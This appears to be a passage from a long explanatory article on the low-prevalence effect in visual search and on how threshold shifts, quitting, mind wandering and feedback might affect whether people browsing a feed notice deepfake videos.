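| Viewing time | As long as the screener needs | A third of a second | The viewer's choice |
| Answer for every item | Required | Required | None |
| Accountability | Retraining, lawsuits | None | None |
| Feedback | Partial | After every answer | Seldom |

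Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something conspicuous while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people counted the passes in a ball game, and about half of them failed to report an actor in a gorilla suit who walked through it. When Wolfe's laboratory placed a picture of a gorilla in a set of lung scans, 20 of 24 radiologists searching for nodules did not report it. The lack of an instruction to look for the gorilla probably matters most. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) point out in *How did I miss that?* that the effect goes away if the experimenter tells people to watch for an occasional gorilla as well. In the low-prevalence effect, by contrast, people know what they are looking for and miss it anyway.

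A viewer who has never thought about whether a clip is genuine is loosely like the people counting passes, although this viewer does see the clip and just doesn't ask whether it is real. Someone who follows the news and is generally aware that fakes exist is more like a radiologist who checks for pneumonia and should also report a tumour. Radiologists call such extra discoveries incidental findings, and *How did I miss that?* describes an attempt to reproduce the problem of missing them in a laboratory.

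Its volunteers memorised three specific objects, such as one particular rabbit, and three broad categories, such as furniture, then searched for all six at once. When the two types of target were equally common, the volunteers missed 9% of the specific objects and 27% of the category members. When category members made up only a fifth of the targets, the volunteers missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category members. The loosely defined targets were easier to miss in both conditions, and rarity widened the gap. "Something fake" is an even looser category than furniture, and people may not recognise a fake even when they look straight at it.

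Accountability gives screeners a reason to keep looking. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that many countries require software that projects images of threats into passengers' bags, and that screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. Radiologists who overlook a cancer can be sued for malpractice. People who scroll past a deepfake face no such consequences and may never learn that they missed it. But accountability does not cancel the low-prevalence effect. The mammogram study found its higher miss rate in the setting where radiologists believed the patients were real.

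A baggage screener must decide about each bag, and that decision is recorded. Someone who watches a fake clip and moves on may have judged it real, suspected it and not cared, or never considered the question. By laboratory definitions, only the viewer who judged it real has missed it. Miss rates from baggage screening and mammography therefore can't be applied directly to a feed. To get a comparable rate, researchers have to ask viewers what they thought of a clip, and the question can make them suspicious of the next one.

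## How rarity changes the viewer's decision

Some possible causes of missing rare targets require things a feed lacks, such as a key to press for every item, so whether the effect carries over to video depends on its cause. The cause with the most evidence is a higher decision threshold. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold at any prevalence for a viewer who only wants to be right as often as possible.

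### The threshold that gives the most right answers

Overall accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), the fakes that a viewer catches plus the real clips that the viewer leaves alone, as shares of all clips. If the viewer raises the threshold a little, some hits turn into misses and some false alarms turn into correct rejections. The change pays as long as it removes more false alarms than hits, so accuracy is highest where the two losses are equal:

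p × (height of the fakes' curve) = (1 − p) × (height of the real clips' curve)

With two bell curves of equal width, centred on d'/2 and −d'/2, the fakes' curve at a point c is e^(c × d') times as high as the real clips' curve. Accuracy therefore peaks where e^(c × d') equals (1 − p)/p. Taking logarithms gives the best threshold, written c*:

c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

When half the clips are fake, (1 − p)/p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold is neutral. When 1% are fake, there are 99 real clips for every fake, and the viewer should say "fake" only if an impression is at least 99 times as likely to come from a fake as from a real clip. With a d' of 1.3, about what Josephs and colleagues measured for face-swap videos, such an impression must be at least 3.5 standard deviations above the midpoint, and only 0.2% of fakes produce one that strong.

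The table gives the hit rate of a viewer who always uses the best threshold.

| Sensitivity (d') | 50% fakes | 20% fakes | 10% fakes | 1% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.6% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1.3 | 74% | 34% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 76% | 64% | 28% |

When 1% of clips are fake, the viewer with a d' of 1.3 would give only about five more right answers per million clips than someone who called everything real.

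Because d' divides the logarithm, halving a viewer's sensitivity doubles the best threshold. With a d' of 0.2, the curves for fake and real clips overlap almost completely, and an impression four times as likely to come from a fake as from a real clip lies nearly seven standard deviations above the midpoint. A viewer who knows that 20% of clips are fake should then almost never call a clip fake. The weaker the visible evidence, the more a sensible viewer relies on prevalence. As fakes become more convincing, sensible viewers will therefore catch fewer of them, both because they will see fewer flaws and because they will need stronger evidence before acting on the flaws they do see.

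### What a miss costs

The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In decision theory, as Kosovicheva and colleagues note, the best threshold depends on the payoffs of the different answers as well as on how common targets are. If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the formula becomes:

c* = ln[(1 − p)/(p × R)] / d'

The best threshold is neutral again when R equals (1 − p)/p. At 1% prevalence, a miss must therefore be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At 11%, the share of deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in searches on risky subjects, it must be about eight times as bad.

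A viewer with a d' of 1.3 and a neutral threshold would catch about 7 of the 10 fakes in 1,000 clips and wrongly flag about 255 real ones, or some 34 false alarms per hit. This average is below 99 because it includes the most obvious fakes. Among the least obvious clips that this viewer flags, there are 99 false alarms per hit.

Radiologists plainly take the consequences of errors into account. In the clinic phase of the mammogram study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, a reader trying only to be right as often as possible would have found fewer than 1% of the cancers, but the radiologists found 70%. Their threshold (0.16) and sensitivity (about 1.4) imply that they behaved as if missing a cancer was roughly 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman if they had adjusted to the 1% prevalence in the queue, or about 270 times as bad if they still assumed the usual 0.3%.

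The low-prevalence effect may not be a mistake. In a review of why people overlook things in plain sight, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue that such failures are an unavoidable by-product of processes that serve people well most of the time. On this view, searchers who miss a third of rare targets may be setting a threshold that is reasonable given their own incentives. Most volunteers are paid the same however many targets they miss, and every extra second of searching delays the end of the session.

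The case for calling this an error is that people raise their thresholds for reporting a target when targets are rare, even when they know that misses matter more. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, told volunteers to treat the task like airport security, where they must not miss any "dangerous" item, and warned them against answering "absent" automatically. Volunteers who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the targets when 2% of images contained one, compared with 10% when half did. However, they faced no consequences for ignoring the instructions.

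Researchers have also tested whether rewarding people for finding rare targets helps. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) asked volunteers to look for three targets at once under a time limit, with points counting towards a £25 lottery. When the rarer targets earned more points, volunteers found them faster and missed fewer than when all three earned the same. Prevalence still had more influence than reward. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also describe one earlier experiment in which people combined value and prevalence in a nearly ideal way, and two whose findings contradict the idea that reward restores detection. People seem to respond to incentives, but weakly when the stakes are small.

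For someone browsing, the more serious problem is that missing a fake mostly harms other people. Believing a fake riot video may not affect the viewer at all, but it may do great harm to people in the neighbourhood it shows. Wrongly dismissing real footage of a flood also does harm, sometimes to the viewer. A threshold for calling a video fake that suits the viewer can therefore be much too high for everyone else.

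### How far real thresholds move

People raise their thresholds less than they should according to the formula. The table compares the actual increase with the formula's for three experiments that also measured false alarms. In Peltier and Becker's letter search, students found 58% of targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10% prevalence, while their false alarm rate fell from about 2% to 0.4%.

| Experiment | Change in prevalence | d' | Rise in c by the formula | Actual rise in c |
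|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search (Fleck and Mitroff) | 50% to 10% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Tool search (Fleck and Mitroff) | 50% to 2% | 3.7 | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| Letter search (Peltier and Becker) | 50% to 10% | 2.3 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Road hazards (Kosovicheva and colleagues) | 50% to 4% | 2.4 | 1.34 | 0.75 |

The threshold rises by between just over half and three-quarters of the recommended amount. A difference in how bad misses and false alarms are can't explain the gap. If a miss is always R times as bad as a false alarm, R lowers the best threshold by the same amount at every prevalence, so the difference between the best thresholds at two prevalences stays the same. The figures for the tool search are rough because they rest on only four to seven false alarms per condition, from ten volunteers.

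A likelier explanation is that a person's threshold follows the prevalence they have learned, which lags behind the true one. The drivers in the road-hazard experiment, for example, practised on 40 clips in which hazards were common before the session in which hazards were rare. They were told hazards would now be relatively rare, but not how rare.

Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, tested whether people's decisions lag behind a change in how common a hazard is. Their 48 students played firefighters who had to remove explosive cylinders from a smoke-filled virtual building. Each search contained 25 cylinders, and during training an average of either two or six were explosive. The researchers then told the students, truthfully, whether explosive cylinders would become more or less common. Students who now faced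 fewer of them than in training removed more harmless cylinders than students for whom nothing had changed. Despite what they had been told, they still acted on what they had experienced in training.

A threshold can follow a gradual change in prevalence more closely. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) raised and lowered prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 searches. The volunteers' thresholds rose and fell with it, while their sensitivity stayed the same.

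### When searchers stop looking

The decision threshold describes how a person judges a single impression. Someone searching a suitcase full of objects must also decide when to stop checking them. The quitting threshold is the point at which the searcher gives up and answers "nothing there". Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that rarity changes both thresholds.

In one model of visual search, a searcher checks objects one at a time. If an object looks enough like a target to pass the decision threshold, the searcher answers "present" and stops. If no object passes before the time spent reaches the quitting threshold, the searcher answers "absent". When targets are rare, people require an object to look more like a target before they answer "present", and they also give up sooner. They can therefore miss a target by looking at it and rejecting it, or by never getting to it.

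Suppose a bag holds 16 objects and a screener who checks them all finds 90% of weapons. If the screener stops after 12 objects, a quarter of the weapons go unexamined and the screener finds only about 68%. If the screener also uses a stricter decision threshold and recognises only 80% of the weapons examined, the share found drops to 60%.

Quitting early also lowers false alarms, because the screener judges fewer harmless objects. In this example, stopping after 12 objects lowers the false alarm rate from 2% to 1.5%. The d' calculated from the new rates falls from 3.3 to 2.6 and c rises from 0.39 to 0.86, even though the screener judges each object exactly as before. An incomplete search can therefore look like a mixture of lost sensitivity and greater caution. This may partly explain why the radiologists' d' also seemed to fall in the clinic.

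Response times provide part of the evidence for a separate quitting threshold. Wolfe and Van Wert used simulated bags, 98% of which contained a target, to test whether people simply answer faster and more carelessly whenever they give the same answer most of the time. False alarms rose, as expected with a lower decision threshold, but the very frequent "present" answers did not speed up. The rare "absent" answers became much slower, which suggests that people kept searching for a target they felt sure was there.

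Among Peltier and Becker's 141 students, those who spent longer on images without a target also found many more of the rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). Searchers adjust this time to their recent experience. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers tracked volunteers' eyes and controlled when a target appeared in the display. When targets appeared early, volunteers gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds sooner (about 25%) and inspected fewer items.

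But more time alone does not solve the problem. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which Wolfe's team gave volunteers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. The volunteers slowed down, but their miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that the volunteers may have made up their minds and then waited, or delayed the start of the search. The result also fits a decision threshold that stays high however long people look.

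### Starting closer to "real"

In another account, noisy evidence accumulates over time until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person gives the answer for that boundary. According to Tai and colleagues, accumulation starts nearer the "distractor" boundary when targets are rare. The equivalent for video is a viewer who starts each clip leaning towards "real".

This leaning can be strong even in an ideal viewer. At 20% prevalence, the odds that a clip is fake are 1 to 4 before it starts, and each detail then shifts those odds. Suppose the viewer answers once 95% sure, at odds of 19 to 1 for "fake" or 1 to 19 for "real". If the evidence comes in small steps and the clip lasts long enough, the viewer will catch 95% of fakes when half the clips are fake, 79% when a fifth are, and 53% when a tenth are. At 5% prevalence or below, the viewer is at least 95% sure the clip is real before it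 starts and has no reason to examine it.

*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* offers some direct evidence from medicine, though it tested a cue about a single image, not long-run rarity. Novices and pathologists had to identify blast cells, which are immature blood cells. A cue that the next image was likelier to show one moved their starting point slightly towards "blast" in both groups. People may also change how they gather evidence, as *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* concludes.

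This account is largely compatible with the two thresholds. *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* applies the same logic to a whole search, with evidence accumulating towards "present" or "absent" as a person looks at more of the display. People quit when the evidence reaches the "absent" boundary, so starting close to that boundary would make them both faster to quit and harder to convince that a target is present.

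### Slips, unseen targets and wandering minds

Fleck and Mitroff attributed misses of rare targets to slips of the finger. Ten of their volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and ten could not. Before corrections, the group with the key missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%, much like the group without it. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Misses accounted for 94% of the corrections. Even without a correction key or any feedback, volunteers slowed down by about 0.16 seconds right after missing a rare target, which suggests that some of them knew they had missed it.

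This shows that slips cause some misses in a fast, repetitive task, but it's weak evidence that they cause the whole effect. The corrected miss rate was still more than twice as high for rare targets as for common ones. With ten people who each saw 20 rare targets, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Later experiments, including the road-hazard study, found the effect even when people could correct their responses.

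Some searchers look straight at a rare target and fail to recognise it. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, tracked people's eyes during ordinary searches and also showed items in rapid succession. According to Hadjipanayi and colleagues, people were still worse at detecting rare targets when they couldn't stop searching early and slips of the finger were very unlikely. Eye-tracking studies show that people often miss rare targets because they never look at them, and that when they do look, they are more likely to reject a rare target than a common one.

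People often look at a target without recognising it, even when rarity isn't the issue. In *Fixated but Failed to See*, observers failed to recognise the target 26% of the times they looked at it. Zivony and Eimer, in *Predictions about object categories gate awareness of focally attended objects*, tested 613 people with rapid streams of images and found that a wrong expectation can keep someone from noticing an object that has their full attention. Such a failure is hard to distinguish from a high decision threshold, because people answer "absent" both when they need more evidence to accept a target and when they never became aware of it.

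The newest suggestion is that people's minds wander when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had volunteers search for a letter T of a particular colour among Ls. They analysed data from 60 people after excluding 11 whose response times suggested poor engagement. Targets appeared in 10% of the 1,420 displays for 27 of the volunteers and in half of the displays for the other 33. After a quarter of the searches, the volunteers reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They were not told whether their answers were right.

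Volunteers were less likely to find a target when their minds wandered, and more likely to find one when targets were common. In a statistical model of the log-odds of finding a target, the coefficient was −0.72 for mind wandering (95% interval −0.83 to −0.60) and 0.58 for high prevalence (0.37 to 0.80). Volunteers also reported less mind wandering when targets were common, both after finding a target and after missing one. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence. Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another, favoured it by about 8 to 10 over models that included both. A second measure, of how well each model would predict new data, did not clearly separate them.

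Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind wandering explains much of the effect, and that prevalence probably has some direct influence too. Their results suggest that this direct influence is substantial. Mind wandering increased false alarms and slowed people down on displays without a target, whereas rarity has the opposite effects. If rarity worked only by distracting people, its effects should match those of mind wandering.

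Another problem is that volunteers reported mind wandering after the search. Rarity clearly went with more mind wandering only on displays that contained a target. On displays without one, which made up 90% of the low-prevalence group's searches, the difference was small and its interval included zero. Volunteers couldn't know in advance which displays held a target, so their minds should have wandered about equally before both kinds. Perhaps finding a target made them more likely to say that they had been paying attention, so that some of the reported mind wandering was a result of misses and not a cause. On the other hand, Dewis and colleagues point out that asking about mind wandering so often probably kept people more focused than usual, which would make the study understate its role.

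### The pooled results

The broadest test of these explanations is a meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence of 1–30%, usually 2–5%, with a medium one of 40–60%. Thresholds were 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the interval (−0.11 to 0.37) included zero.

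The pooled result of 1.80 is measured in standard deviations of people's scores, not in units of c. If thresholds varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.4, for instance, it would correspond to a rise in c of 0.72, close to the rises in the earlier table.

When targets are rare, the threshold changes a lot but sensitivity doesn't change consistently, as we would expect if rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to say "present". Mind wandering and unfinished searches should both lower sensitivity, so neither is likely to be the main cause in most experiments, though either could matter in some. Caruso and colleagues estimate that a new study could find sensitivity anywhere from 0.92 standard deviations lower to 0.66 higher when targets are rare. Their range for the threshold is a rise of 0.10 to 3.50, so almost any new study should find that the threshold rises.

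The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, but Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

The shift was larger in studies that told people after each answer whether they were right. It did not differ detectably between novices and professionals, or between searches with no time limit and those with limits under six seconds. It grew roughly linearly with the gap between the two prevalences, by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point. This linear relationship can't hold at the lowest prevalences if people follow anything like the formula, in which a drop from 2% to 1% raises the best threshold about as much as a drop from 30% to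 17%. Few studies have tested prevalences below 1%, where many kinds of deepfake may lie.

### Clips that end or scroll away

Rarity should raise the viewer's threshold for calling a clip fake, however the clip is shown. A viewer who notices a smeared face or an odd shadow still has to decide whether it is odd enough to call the clip fake, and compression, bad lighting and cheap cameras give real clips plenty of small oddities. The road-hazard experiment supports this prediction. Its clips ended automatically after a third of a second, so viewers could not quit early, but rarity still raised their thresholds.

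Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) also found this effect with longer moving displays in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. People watched a changing display continuously, so there was no separate image to give up on and call "absent", but they still missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. As the title indicates, their explanation is that rarity raises the activation threshold, so an item needs a stronger signal before people respond to it.

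*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports the same rise in misses but no change in false alarms. Its explanation is that people who must answer for every image sometimes guess that a doubtful one has no target because most don't, while people who wait for a target to appear don't have to make that decision. *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013) found this kind of guessing in ordinary searches. Volunteers could click on a target or, if they hadn't seen one, press a button to say it was there anyway. They used the button more when targets were common and the search was hard. A feed falls somewhere between ordinary and continuous search. It comes in separate clips, so viewers can easily assume that a doubtful one is probably real like the rest, but they don't have to answer for each clip.

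Scrolling past a clip resembles quitting a search, because the viewer may leave before a flaw appears. If a flaw shows at one random moment in a 20-second clip and the viewer leaves after five seconds, the flaw will have appeared only a quarter of the time. But people leave because they are bored or have seen enough, not because they have finished checking for fakes. They would leave just as soon if fakes were common, unless they had started to look for them. Short viewing therefore adds misses at any prevalence, while rarity can lower the quitting threshold only for viewers who are actively checking.

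The accumulation account fits clips particularly well, because a clip can end before the evidence reaches either boundary. A viewer who began close to "real" will usually still be close to it when the clip ends, and a fake with few visible flaws will have shifted their judgment very little. Scrolling away sooner leaves even less time for evidence to build up.

Habitual key presses matter least, because a feed has no "absent" key. The nearest equivalent is sharing a clip a moment before doubting it, which the viewer can often undo. Failures to recognise a visible flaw should carry over to feeds, since viewers usually attend to what the people in a clip are doing and can easily look at a garbled street sign behind them without reading it.

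Mind wandering means something different when people are browsing. Dewis and colleagues counted volunteers as distracted if they were not thinking about the search. By that definition, someone browsing could watch a clip with complete attention and still count as distracted, because checking whether the clip was real was never their task.

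## Why feedback decides whether rarity causes misses

In many experiments on rare targets, people learned after each answer whether they were right. People browsing a feed seldom get such feedback. Without feedback, rarity often doesn't cause extra misses, and in some tasks it reduces misses because people start to accept borderline items as targets.

### How a category widens

Psychologists call this opposite effect prevalence-induced concept change. As clear examples of a category become rare, people widen the category to include items they used to leave out. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in seven experiments with Harvard students.

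In the first experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The dots came from a scale of 100 colours, from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other, the blue end supplied half of the first 200 dots, and its share then fell in steps to 6%. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right. By the last 200 dots, the second group was answering "blue" for many colours in the middle of the scale that it had earlier judged not blue. The first group's judgments hardly changed.

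The researchers then tried to prevent the effect. They told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the students still widened the category. Asking some students to judge each colour the same way throughout did not help either. Others received the same instruction and heard that the five most consistent students would each win $10. They widened the category about 30% less, going by the coefficients in the statistical model. A sudden drop in blue dots from 50% to 6% had the same effect as a gradual one. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students narrowed the category.

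Two further experiments tested judgements other than colour. In one, 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces belonged to someone threatening. When faces from the threatening half of the scale fell from 50% to 6% of the total, students began to judge faces as threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch but was described as a remedy for itching.

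The students had no outside standard for checking their answers. Levari and colleagues point out that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer, so the researchers could not calculate d' or c in the usual way. By contrast, whether a video is a recording of something that happened does have a correct answer.

### Why feedback reverses the shift

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed 51 volunteers who each did the dot task with feedback and without it, judging 600 dots each time. In both sessions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People then became less likely to call a given shade blue when they had feedback, which is the usual low-prevalence effect, and more likely when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed either way.

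Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track both how often they say "yes" and how often they are wrong, and that rarity pushes the two in opposite directions. For example, the viewer from the earlier 1,000-clip example, with a d' of 1.80 and a threshold of 0.38, makes 150 misses and 50 false alarms when half the clips are fake, but 3 misses and 99 false alarms when only ten are. Anyone who sees the second set of mistakes marked will conclude that they say "fake" too readily and will raise their threshold.

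A viewer who is never told which calls were wrong notices only that they now call 106 of every 1,000 clips fake, down from 400. This could mean that fakes have become rare, or that the viewer has become too lenient with doubtful clips and should flag more of them. A viewer who fully accepted the second explanation and went back to calling 400 clips fake would catch about 9 of the 10 fakes but wrongly flag about 391 real clips.

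Lyu and colleagues found the same reversal with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, but only among people whose first session had no feedback. Those who started with feedback kept the strict threshold they had learned in that session.

People can learn that targets are rare without feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes an earlier study in which volunteers and experts became stricter without feedback, because the researchers told them the prevalence before each block. The radiologists in the mammogram study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe probably knew from experience how rare cancer is in screening. Feedback therefore seems to matter mainly because it changes what people believe about prevalence.

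### Tasks where the effect reversed, disappeared or shrank

The blast-cell experiment tested whether the pattern holds for realistic images. In it, 25 novices and 21 experts, most of the experts being laboratory technologists who regularly examine blood, judged whether photographs of white blood cells showed blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Blast cells made up 50% of the images at first and 20% later. With feedback, both groups raised their thresholds when blast cells became rarer, though the experts raised theirs by less. Without feedback, neither group changed its threshold significantly. Among novices who began without feedback, c went from 0.04 to −0.09, a small move towards "blast" that could be due to chance.

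Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found much the same in a far larger group of 803 people, many of them medical students, who used a phone app to label skin lesions as cancers or harmless moles. With feedback, people were stricter in blocks where 20% of the lesions were cancers than in blocks where half were. Without feedback, c was 0.34 when half the lesions were cancers and 0.31 when 20% were, again a difference that could be due to chance.

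Face matching, or judging whether two photographs show the same person, is closer to spotting a deepfake. In *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) made pairs of different people rare and found that this affected volunteers only when they received feedback after each answer. Studies of face matching without feedback disagree slightly. According to the review in the blast-cell paper, one found that people became more willing to report a mismatch when mismatches were rare, another found a small change in that direction, and a third found no change.

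*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, a conference abstract by Cox (2026), reports that rarity had different effects with and without feedback when people searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 80% of the displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 volunteers who received feedback missed the T more often when it was rare. For the 98 who received none, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms.

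In the road-hazard study by Kosovicheva and colleagues, drivers missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but this rise disappeared without feedback. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, did a finer analysis of the same data. Using danger ratings from 0 to 1 that 48 other drivers had given each clip, they estimated how dangerous a clip had to look before drivers were as likely as not to report a hazard. When hazards were rare, that threshold rose by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 without it. The smaller rise was still statistically significant, so in this task withholding feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it.

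Some of the effect of rarity remained without feedback, perhaps because drivers still read in the instructions that hazards would be relatively rare. Kosovicheva and colleagues also showed these drivers their overall accuracy every 60 clips.

| Task | Prevalence of targets | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots (Lyu and colleagues) | 50%, then 10% | Stricter when rare | Reversed |
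| Rounded shapes (Lyu and colleagues) | 50%, then 10% | Stricter when rare | Reversed, unless a session with feedback came first |
| Letter search (Cox) | 80% and 20% | More misses when rare | No change in misses, more false alarms |
| Face matching (Papesh and colleagues) | Equal or low | Stricter when rare | Removed |
| Skin lesions (Wolfe) | 50% and 20% | Stricter when rare | Removed |
| Blast cells (Lyu and colleagues) | 50%, then 20% | Stricter when rare | Removed |
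| Road hazards (Song and Wolfe) | 50% and 4% | Stricter when rare | Reduced by more than half |

The clearest reversals come from tasks in which judges decide for themselves where the category begins. The blast-cell paper suggests that a clear standard makes people less likely to widen the category, but adds that nobody has tested this systematically. The size of the drop in prevalence may also matter, since the experiments with cells and lesions lowered it only to 20%, while those with dots and shapes lowered it to 10% or less.

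Spotting a deepfake falls somewhere between judging whether a dot is blue and identifying a blast cell. Whether a clip is fake is a matter of fact, as it is with a blast cell, but the viewer usually can't check, and "looks a bit off" is at least as vague as "blue".

The effects of feedback also continue after it stops. After a session with feedback, novices in the blast-cell experiment began the next session, without feedback, at a c of 0.89, although half the cells were blast cells again. Novices who had not yet received any feedback started at 0.04. Wolfe found that people who had just done a low-prevalence block with feedback were stricter in the next block, whether it came immediately or days later. Viewers who have learned from feedback that fakes are rare might therefore remain reluctant to call something fake in a feed that gives no feedback.

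### Feedback after each answer and feedback in summaries

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues covers only visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. Thresholds rose 0.97 standard deviations more in studies with feedback after every answer than in studies without feedback (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). The interval is wide because the comparison is mostly between separate experiments, which also differed in other ways.

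That leaves a sizeable effect without feedback. The rise averaged 1.80 standard deviations over all the studies, so those without feedback must have averaged at least about 0.8. Searchers may have learned about rarity from instructions or from how seldom they found an obvious target. Someone who finds no T in 30 displays can be fairly sure that Ts are rare, but someone who notices no fakes in 30 videos can't be as sure that fakes are rare, because they may have missed some.

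Feedback summaries after a block of trials did not reliably change how much the threshold rose. The rise was an estimated 0.14 standard deviations smaller than with no feedback, with an interval from 0.27 larger to 0.55 smaller. All six estimates came from one publication, so they are limited evidence about summaries in general. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies that give feedback after every answer may overstate the low-prevalence effect in workplaces where people rarely get feedback.

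Workplaces can hardly give people the feedback they get in the laboratory. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, notes that if someone already knew whether each document was fake, no person would need to check it. The same is true of clips in a feed.

### What feedback a feed provides

People do get some feedback while browsing. A commenter points out that a hand has six fingers, a platform adds an AI label, a newspaper reports that a popular riot video was fabricated, or a friend tells them that something they shared is fake. A friend's correction is embarrassing and probably the hardest of these to forget.

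Nearly all of this feedback concerns fakes. Few people comment to confirm that ordinary footage of a flood is real. Viewers therefore seldom learn that they wrongly dismissed a real clip, and almost never hear that they were right to trust one, which is the most common feedback in a low-prevalence experiment. Feedback on fakes is also incomplete. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms leave many deepfakes unlabelled, and people are presumably least likely to expose the most convincing ones. Some feedback is wrong, such as comments insisting that a real clip is AI.

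Two experiments suggest that feedback about misses alone can have different effects. In one version of the road-hazard study, drivers heard only about the hazards they had missed. Song and Wolfe report that the drivers' threshold still rose by 0.23 on the danger scale when hazards were rare. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback after each block exaggerated how much people had missed, and they became too willing to report cancer. The drivers had few hazards to miss, and long stretches without a message may have led them to think hazards were rare. A person who reads about another exposed fake every day may react more like the people in the mammography task.

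### Two predictions for viewers

One prediction is that viewers come to assume that fakes are rare, require stronger evidence before calling a clip fake, and so miss more fakes. The other is that viewers who get no corrections start calling odd-looking real clips fake.

The second prediction depends on fakes becoming rarer, not just on their being rare. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, categories widened after targets had been common and then became scarce. The same might happen to someone who moves from a quiz or a feed full of AI slop to a feed of mostly real news clips. But AI content has been growing, and students narrowed their category of blue when blue dots became more common. By that logic, viewers without feedback would become less inclined to call borderline clips fake as fakes spread. The explanation based on counting one's own "yes" answers also assumes that people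 give answers, so it wouldn't apply to someone who scrolls past 300 clips without judging any.

### Evidence that people call real media fake

A study in *Acta Psychologica* by the psychologist Dominique Makowski and colleagues provides striking evidence of too much suspicion. According to Dolan (2025), *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds*, 150 people first rated 109 photographs of faces for qualities such as attractiveness and trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that AI had generated about half of the faces and asked them to judge which ones were fake. All the faces were real, but people called about 44% of them fake.

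In this study the prevalence of fakes was zero and the false alarm rate was high, at 44%, as the widening account would predict. But the researchers had announced a prevalence of one half, and 44% is slightly below that. A viewer with a neutral threshold who could barely tell real faces from generated ones (d' = 0.3) would produce the same false alarm rate, so no leaning towards "fake" is needed to explain it. The study also had no comparison group that heard a lower number or none, so it can't show how much of the suspicion came from the announcement. Dolan notes that people had seen every face before they judged it, which may also have affected their answers.

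Sarfraz and colleagues did not tell their viewers how many of the clips were AI-generated, which makes their test a little more like ordinary viewing. Viewers mistook real clips for fakes 36% of the time, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to doubt authentic footage once people know that AI content may be present. But the earlier comparison of tests showed that these viewers leaned slightly towards "real" overall. Because half of the clips were fake throughout, the test can't show how rarity affects viewers' judgments.

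A third study, *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* by Altay and colleagues, also varied prevalence, though with written headlines. Americans saw sets of headlines in which the share of false ones ranged from a small minority to a large majority. Those who saw more false headlines trusted the news less and became more overconfident about spotting falsehoods, but the share of false headlines did not change how accurate people judged the headlines to be. This result fits neither prediction, since both imply that prevalence should change how people judge individual items.

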